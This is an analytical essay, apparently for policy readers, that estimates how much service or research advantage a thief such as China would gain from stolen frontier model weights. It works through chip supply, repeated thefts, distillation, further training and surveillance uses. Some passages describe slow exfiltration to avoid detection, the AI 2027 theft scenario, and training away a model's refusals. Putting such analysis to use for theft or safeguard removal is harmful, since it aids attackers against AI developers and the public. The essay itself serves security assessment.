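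Assuming the thief uses a quarter of the stock is bold, since our middle case was 10%, or 200,000 H100e, and our high case was 30%. Starting from 200,000 and adding 28,000 a month, China would need 10.7 months to reach 500,000, which is too long if the stolen model's lead lasts seven months.

Uncertainty about China's total chip stock matters less than uncertainty about the usable share. Adding the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports, smuggling and domestic production gives 1.15 million H100e, and adding the high ends gives 3 million. These totals differ by less than a factor of three, and even that exaggerates the uncertainty, since all three sources are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. Our low and high cases for the usable share differ by a factor of 15.

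Other counts of the total are close to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports, based on customs and production records, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be 2 million of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. A ChinaTalk reader cites a speech on a Chinese government website that claims 1.59 million petaflops by the same date. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 1.6 million H100e.

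For a theft at the end of 2026, China's stock of chips should be larger. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate and Huawei met expectations, China would have added about 1.36 million H100e during the year, and the 500,000 chips would be 15% of the stock instead of 25%. But the new chips are probably already in use. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in the year to October, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that if usable chips were idle. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

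Concentrating chips on one model is hard even within a single firm. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that much of Google's computing power isn't available to its own AI lab, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other things. A Chinese ministry would have to concentrate chips from several competing firms, which would be harder.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI because AI is a "parallel computing problem", so China can make up for weak chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him and disagrees. His argument is stronger for inference than for training, but it is no reason to raise a total counted in H100e, which already includes the weak chips.

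The estimate that China adds 113,000 H100e a month may be too high. On paper, a Huawei 910C equals 0.76 of an H100, but Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports a lower figure from DeepSeek's tests. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, the 113,000 would do the work of 98,000. Gathering the fleet would then take 5.1 months instead of 4.4, which doesn't change the result for any of the four leads.

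### If Beijing lets in the H200s

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could have a much larger effect. If Beijing released them on the day of the theft and all of them were running the stolen model two months later, the fleet of 500,000 would be ready by then. A stock of *F* chips that starts after a delay of *d* provides *F*(*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*) lead-weighted chip-months, so with a seven-month lead (*L*) these chips would provide about 1.07 million. A quarter of China's normal inflow would provide 229,000 over the same period.

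The owners would want to keep some of the chips. If the model got only a quarter of them, or 150,000, the fleet would still take about 12 months to finish. But over a seven-month lead, those 150,000 chips would provide 268,000 lead-weighted chip-months, more than the normal inflow would provide at the same share.

The licence terms make the stockpile a little less surprising. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. The United States had approved ten companies, according to Financial Express, so together they might be entitled to as many as a million chips.

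Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping doesn't affect chips already in Hong Kong, but it makes a second batch less likely. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company has just set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent.

### If progress slows down

An 8-point lead lasts about seven months if non-stolen alternatives improve by 14 points a year, and 14 months if they improve at half that pace. At the slower pace, all of China's new chips would provide more than nine months of full service instead of two and a half. A quarter of those chips would still be too few for full service, with 392,000 H100e in place when the lead ended, but their lead-weighted total would rise from 229,000 to 915,000.

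The quarter share would finish in time only if the alternatives' progress slowed to about 5.5 points a year. That is slower than before reasoning models, so it would require something drastic, such as a very effective crackdown on distillation combined with a shortage of training chips.

### If each chip can serve more people

Better serving software could help the thief more than a change in any of the chip inflows. If the thief's engineers are as good as DeepSeek's, and its users' prompts repeat as much as those of DeepSeek's users, the same service needs about a sixth of the chips it would need at SemiAnalysis' speed for the H200. The job that needed 500,000 chips would then need about 83,000. A thief who gets a quarter of China's new chips could gather that many in three months, before a four-month lead runs out. The thief who gets 5,000 chips a month could gather enough for the smaller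 job in less than two months.

This makes the target fleet the weakest part of the comparison. But DeepSeek's figures come from a model its own engineers designed, so a thief would probably start well below DeepSeek's level and improve over several months, while the stolen model's lead shrank.

New hardware also helps, though China gets less of the benefit. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch's *AI chips*, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If a thief's chips improved as much, the thief would need 283,000 instead of 500,000, and the quarter share would take ten months. Epoch's measure gives more weight to chips with more memory and faster links between them. The best of these come from Nvidia, so China would have to smuggle them.

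Growing demand, by contrast, increases the number of chips a thief needs. Corvino estimates for ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' use of AI through paid programming interfaces is about 40% of the American level, which leaves plenty of room for growth. If use grew fivefold in a year, with no improvement in efficiency, a service that needs 500,000 chips on the day of the theft would need about 855,000 four months later. All of China's new chips over those four months would total only 452,000. A thief who wants to meet growing public demand, rather than serve a fixed number of people, may never get enough chips from new supply alone.

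### Where each verdict changes

The table shows how far the inputs would have to move to reverse each result, taking a seven-month lead and no delay.

| Thief and target | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| China, all new chips, 500,000 | Ready 2.6 months early | The model gets less than 63% of new chips, or the lead is shorter than 4.4 months |
| China, a quarter of new chips, 500,000 | 10.9 months late | The model gets more than 63% of new chips, or 196,000 chips are enough |
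| China, a quarter of its stock, 500,000 | Ready at once | Fewer than 304,000 chips are usable, with a quarter of new chips added |
| No stock, 5,000 a month, 50,000 | 3 months late | The thief gets 7,100 chips a month, or 35,000 are enough |
| No stock, 5,000 a month, 500,000 | 93 months late | The thief gets 71,000 chips a month |

The third result is the most likely to be wrong. The threshold of 304,000 chips is about 15% of the stock at the end of 2025, and our middle case had only 10%. Good data on how busy China's data centres are would reduce this uncertainty more than a better estimate of smuggling. If most of the chips are already serving customers who can't easily switch, China is closer to the second row than the third.

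The fourth result could also change easily. A thief who is three months late with 50,000 chips would be in time if the model could run on 30% fewer chips, and engineers often achieve reductions of that size in the first weeks of running a new model. The thief would also be in time if the lead were more than ten months, so a model stolen long before its release is more dangerous in this case than one already on sale.

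No plausible improvement in software or smuggling would be enough for the last thief. Even with DeepSeek's efficiency, it would need 83,000 chips and almost 17 months to gather them. It would have to find a large existing stock of chips, or keep stealing newer models while it built up its own.

The second result depends on the year. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM to have as much total memory bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. For writing answers, the 2028 output would be equivalent to adding 233,000 H100s a month. A quarter of it would match the bandwidth of 500,000 H100s in less than nine months, instead of 18. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. A quarter of that output would supply the same fleet in two months or less, though by then a frontier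 model may need a much larger one.

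## When the thief steals again or improves the stolen model

The worked cases assume that a thief steals one model and never changes it. But the chips remain useful after that model goes out of date, and a thief who obtains a newer model can run it on them. Chips gathered too late for the first model may therefore be ready in time for a later one.

### A theft every six months

If a thief copies the developer's newest model every six months, and each model still has a seven-month lead when stolen, the thief always gets the next model a month before the previous one's lead ends. The table applies this to the worked cases.

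| Thief and target | One theft | A theft every six months |
|---|---|---|
| China, all new chips, 500,000 | 2.6 months of full service | Full service from month 4.4 onwards |
| China, a quarter of new chips, 500,000 | 39% built when the lead ends | Full service from month 17.9, just before the fourth theft |
| China, a quarter of its stock, 500,000 | 7 months of full service | Full service from the first day onwards |
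| No stock, 5,000 a month, 50,000 | 70% built when the lead ends | Full service from month 10, with the second model |
| No stock, 5,000 a month, 500,000 | 7% built when the lead ends | Full service from month 100, with the 17th model |

Stealing again helps most when the thief depends on new chips. Over 18 months, a stock of 500,000 chips provides 1.75 million lead-weighted chip-months with a single theft and 5.1 million with repeated thefts, about three times as many. An inflow of 28,000 chips a month provides 229,000 with a single theft and 2.4 million with repeated thefts, about ten times as many, because most of those chips arrive after the first model's lead has ended.

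With a four-month lead, the thief would have no advantage over the alternatives for two months out of every six, and would presumably run an open-weight model during those months. Each stolen model also needs new software work. If it takes a month to get each one running on Huawei's chips, a thief with a seven-month lead can keep using the old model during that month, but the average advantage over the alternatives falls from 57% of the full lead to 43%.

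*Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 2026: version 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. A thief who took 4.7 on release day and returned six months later would have missed two versions and found a third that was already 24 days old. Stealing every two months would raise the average advantage to 86% of the full lead if every release were a real improvement, but some may not be, since Maier says users complained that 4.7 was worse than its predecessor.

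### Losing access after the first theft

The thief also risks getting caught each time. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because the company would tighten its security after a theft. But he wouldn't be surprised if they had many chances, since security is hard.

The hackers who broke into SolarWinds then had access to its customers' networks for eight or nine months before anyone caught them. That is long enough for two thefts six months apart. Discovering one intrusion doesn't always prevent another, either. Fireworks AI suffered its second intrusion less than three weeks after it discovered the first. But neither case involved a frontier developer that already knew it had lost its best model.

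In *Security Forecast*, a paper supporting a fictional scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that the US government would learn of a Chinese theft within a month and help the company improve its security. He assumes that moving from protection against criminal gangs and insiders to protection against the most capable states would still take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. A thief might steal again once or twice during that year, though each theft would be harder than the last.

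Dean uses RAND's categories of attacker, in which a standard operation by a state intelligence agency has a budget of up to $10 million and a top-priority one has up to $1 billion. At the price of the diverted Supermicro servers, $1 billion would buy about 55,000 H100e, which would provide roughly 190,000 lead-weighted chip-months over a seven-month lead. Putting a fresh model on an existing fleet of 500,000 chips would provide 1.75 million lead-weighted chip-months. A government with a large fleet could therefore justify spending a great deal on a second theft, while one with few chips would do better to buy more.

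Better security can also slow a theft without stopping it. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of preventing a theft that takes less than two months. A patient thief could take longer. Copying out a 3-terabyte model over 60 days requires about 0.6 megabytes a second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream. That may be hard to notice, but the model loses two months of its lead during the transfer. If the lead was initially seven months, a thief with 500,000 chips would get only half the value of an instant theft.

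A thief who has only one chance can wait until the chips are ready. With 28,000 new chips a month, China would have 504,000 after 18 months. Stealing a model then would provide about 2 million lead-weighted chip-months, almost nine times as much as stealing one today and starting the fleet from nothing. Waiting is better on average if the thief's secret access has more than about a 12% chance of lasting until then. In the meantime, the fleet can run open-weight models without giving anyone reason to suspect anything. Having only one chance therefore limits how often a thief can renew the model, but it doesn't mean the theft will come too early.

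### Training the stolen model further

A thief who can't steal again can still train the stolen model. If the model starts *M* − *A* points above the thief's honest alternatives, which gain *g* points a month, and further training adds *a* points a month, the remaining lead becomes

*L* = (*M* − *A*) / (*g* − *a*).

A seven-month lead lasts 14 months if the thief improves the model half as fast as the alternatives improve, and it never ends if the thief improves the model just as fast.

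Some of this training takes little compute. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3. It reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours and that the work on R1, including an experimental forerunner, took about 147,000, or 5% as much. About 200 chips could do the R1 work in a month. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for the standard V3.

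A thief shouldn't expect a jump like that, because V3 had done little of the long reasoning that R1's training taught, whereas the developer of a frontier model in late 2026 has presumably made the easy improvements already. Successive open-weight releases are probably a better guide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 3 points more on the ECI than Kimi K2.5, released three months earlier. If K2.6 is mostly K2.5 with more training, as the names and identical size suggest, Moonshot gained about a point a month, close to the 1.17 points a month at the frontier. Z.ai gained 2 points in the two months or so between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, about the same pace. These are only hints, because the uncertainty in the scores is larger than either gain. Both companies were also improving models they had built themselves, unlike a thief.

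The thief doesn't get the developer's training data or methods with the weights. But Banerjee thinks that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might get secrets out of it by asking. He also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. Dean agrees that methods are harder to protect than weights. He estimates that about a thousand employees at a leading company could repeat important methods from memory, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy some. So a company that blocks all large data transfers could still leak the methods a thief needs to keep the stolen model up to date.

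As for data, the stolen model can write much of its own. Ord explains the method with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go:

- The starting model looks at a position and estimates which moves are good and who will win.
- A search program calls the model thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies. The two together play much better than the model alone, but each move takes far more computing.
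- DeepMind had this stronger combination play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the model to predict the search's choices and the winner without searching.
- The improved model went back into the search program, and the cycle started again.

A thief could improve the stolen model in a similar way, by letting it reason at length, keeping the best answers and training it on those. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other subjects, the thief needs another way to tell good answers from bad ones, and experience helps with that.

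Training the stolen model further also takes chips away from users, but the longer lead may be worth it. If training doubles the lead, a thief with a stock of chips could use up to half of them for training and still come out ahead, and a thief that relies on new chips could use up to three quarters. If training extends the lead by only a fifth, to 8.4 months, those limits fall to 17% and 31%.

Only a country with an AI industry can do much to improve a stolen model. China has developers who could take over the work, though they wouldn't be improving their own models in the meantime. A criminal gang could run a cheap round of training to remove the model's refusals, but it is unlikely to keep pace with Moonshot.

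### Making a smaller copy

A thief short of chips can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one. Having the weights makes this easier than distilling a model through its public service, because nobody limits or blocks the thief's queries. The thief can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the text.

DeepSeek tested this kind of copying when it released R1. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained several existing open-weight models on them. The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported for three of Alibaba's Qwen models after this training.

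| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter copy kept about nine tenths of R1's score in each subject. It fits on a single H100, while R1 needs nine, so it greatly helps somebody with one server. It helps a large service much less, because it uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1. The 14-billion-parameter copy should need a bit over a third of R1's arithmetic per token, but it scored 10 to 13 points lower than R1. Both copies also store more data for each token of context than R1 does, which would reduce their advantage in long conversations.

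Distillation improved the small model far more than direct training did. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for right answers) but without R1's examples, the model scored only 47.0 in mathematics. A thief with a good large model can therefore use it to make a much better small model than reinforcement learning alone would produce.

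For wide deployment, the thief has to weigh the extra users a copy can serve against the lost advantage. Suppose the copy needs 1/*q* as many chips to serve the same number of users and keeps a share *k* of the stolen model's lead over the alternatives. If the lead shrinks steadily, it starts at *k* times its original size and lasts *kL* months instead of *L*, so a fixed stock of chips provides *qk*² times as much useful service as before. If the chips arrive over time, fewer of them arrive before the lead ends, and the factor is *qk*³.

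| Chips needed | Share of lead kept | Value with a stock | Value with an inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 75% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| A third | 50% | 0.75 times | 0.4 times |
| A tenth | 50% | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |

The share in the table is different from the nine tenths of R1's score that Qwen 32B kept. If a frontier model scored 80 on a test and the best open-weight model scored 74, a copy that kept nine tenths of the frontier model's score would get 72 and have no lead. But it's fairer to compare a small copy with small open-weight models, which may be further behind.

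The thief who gets a quarter of China's new chips and has a seven-month lead would need 17.9 months to gather the 500,000 chips for the original model, so the lead would run out before full service began. A copy that needed a tenth of the chips would require only 50,000, which would take 1.8 months to gather. If that copy kept half the lead, the thief would have 1.7 months of full service. A copy that needed a third of the chips would take six months to deploy, so it would have to keep at least 85% of the lead to be ready in time. Small copies seem most useful for the easy requests that make up most of a public service, but an ordinary open-weight model is often good enough for those already.

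### Using the model for research

A stolen model could also help the thief develop its own models. Any progress the thief makes this way remains after the stolen model is out of date, and could give it a better model to run on the chips it has gathered.

The best-known account of such a theft is fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and an imaginary Chinese one, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess at how events could go, and they have since moved some of its dates later. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on better algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy it in under two hours, taking about 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers. An AI system that monitors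 network traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's security improves enough that China doesn't get another model.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, close to ChinaTalk's count if rented chips are included. By August 2027 China's share is 10%, almost all of it working for DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. DeepCent was six months behind before the theft and is now two months behind, but the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

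So even in a scenario where AI speeds up research enormously, a single theft narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because running the model takes less computing power than the experiments do. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its newest model and 25% for the experiments those copies design. A thief with few chips could run plenty of artificial researchers but would have to ration their experiments. In the scenario, China has also put its chips into research, so they aren't available to serve the public.

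Anthropic showed little sign of such a speed-up in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI, and that the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders read this, but it says external testing supported these findings. One outside tester, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had access for ten business days and tried to assess whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. Anthropic reviewed METR's published summary before METR signed off on it.

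The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any of it. The two findings are more compatible than they appear. Even if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace that way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

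The benefit of a stolen model depends on how much more it speeds up research than the open-weight model the thief already has. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stolen model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the open-weight model 1.3 times. Seven months with the stolen model would then be worth 1.4 extra months of progress. That would give the thief's own next model a slightly longer lead, but it wouldn't make up for a fleet that is 11 months late. If the stolen model instead made research three times as fast, as at OpenBrain, the thief would gain almost 12 extra months of work on algorithms. In the scenario, about half of all AI progress comes from algorithms, so that would be about six months of overall progress, if the thief had enough chips for the experiments.

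This argument is therefore weak for the models of September 2026 but could quickly become strong. Reuters reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. By the earlier estimates, 5,000 H100e could run about that many agents for an eight-hour day, even at the slower serving speed, so a thief could have that many working long before it had a national service.

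### When good enough is enough

Some uses don't require the thief to be ahead of anybody. Banerjee lists mass surveillance among the things a thief could do with a model after removing its safeguards. A government that wants to read everyone's messages needs a model that understands them well enough, and such a model will still work for this purpose after a better one is released. The same is true of translating official documents or answering routine questions about taxes.

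For such uses the stolen model never goes out of date, so a fleet that takes 18 months to build is still worth having at the end. But a fixed standard also makes it easier for open-weight models to catch up. They only have to reach the standard, which may be well below the stolen model. If the task requires a score of *H*, the theft gives the thief something it couldn't otherwise have for only

(*H* − *A*) / *g*

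months, where *A* is the score of the best honest alternative. When GPT-5.5 Pro led GLM-5.2 by 8.6 points, the full lead would have lasted a little over seven months. For a task that needed a score halfway between them, it would have lasted less than four. For a task that GLM-5.2 could already do, there was no lead, and the thief could have started without stealing anything.

During that shorter period the advantage doesn't fade, because the stolen model can do the job and the alternatives can't. If the standard the job requires is halfway between the alternatives' starting level and the stolen model's level, a fixed stock of chips provides the same total advantage as it does with a steadily shrinking lead. A steady inflow of chips provides a quarter less, because fewer chips arrive before the period ends.

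The standard a model must meet can also change. If people know that a government uses a model to read their messages, they may learn to write in ways it misinterprets, and the government then needs a better model, though this is less of a concern for a tax office.

If the government in the surveillance example gets a quarter of China's new chips and needs 500,000 of them, it can't cover the whole country until month 18. By then an open-weight model can probably do the surveillance. The theft lets the government start partial surveillance earlier, but it doesn't bring full coverage any sooner, because that depends on when the government has enough chips.
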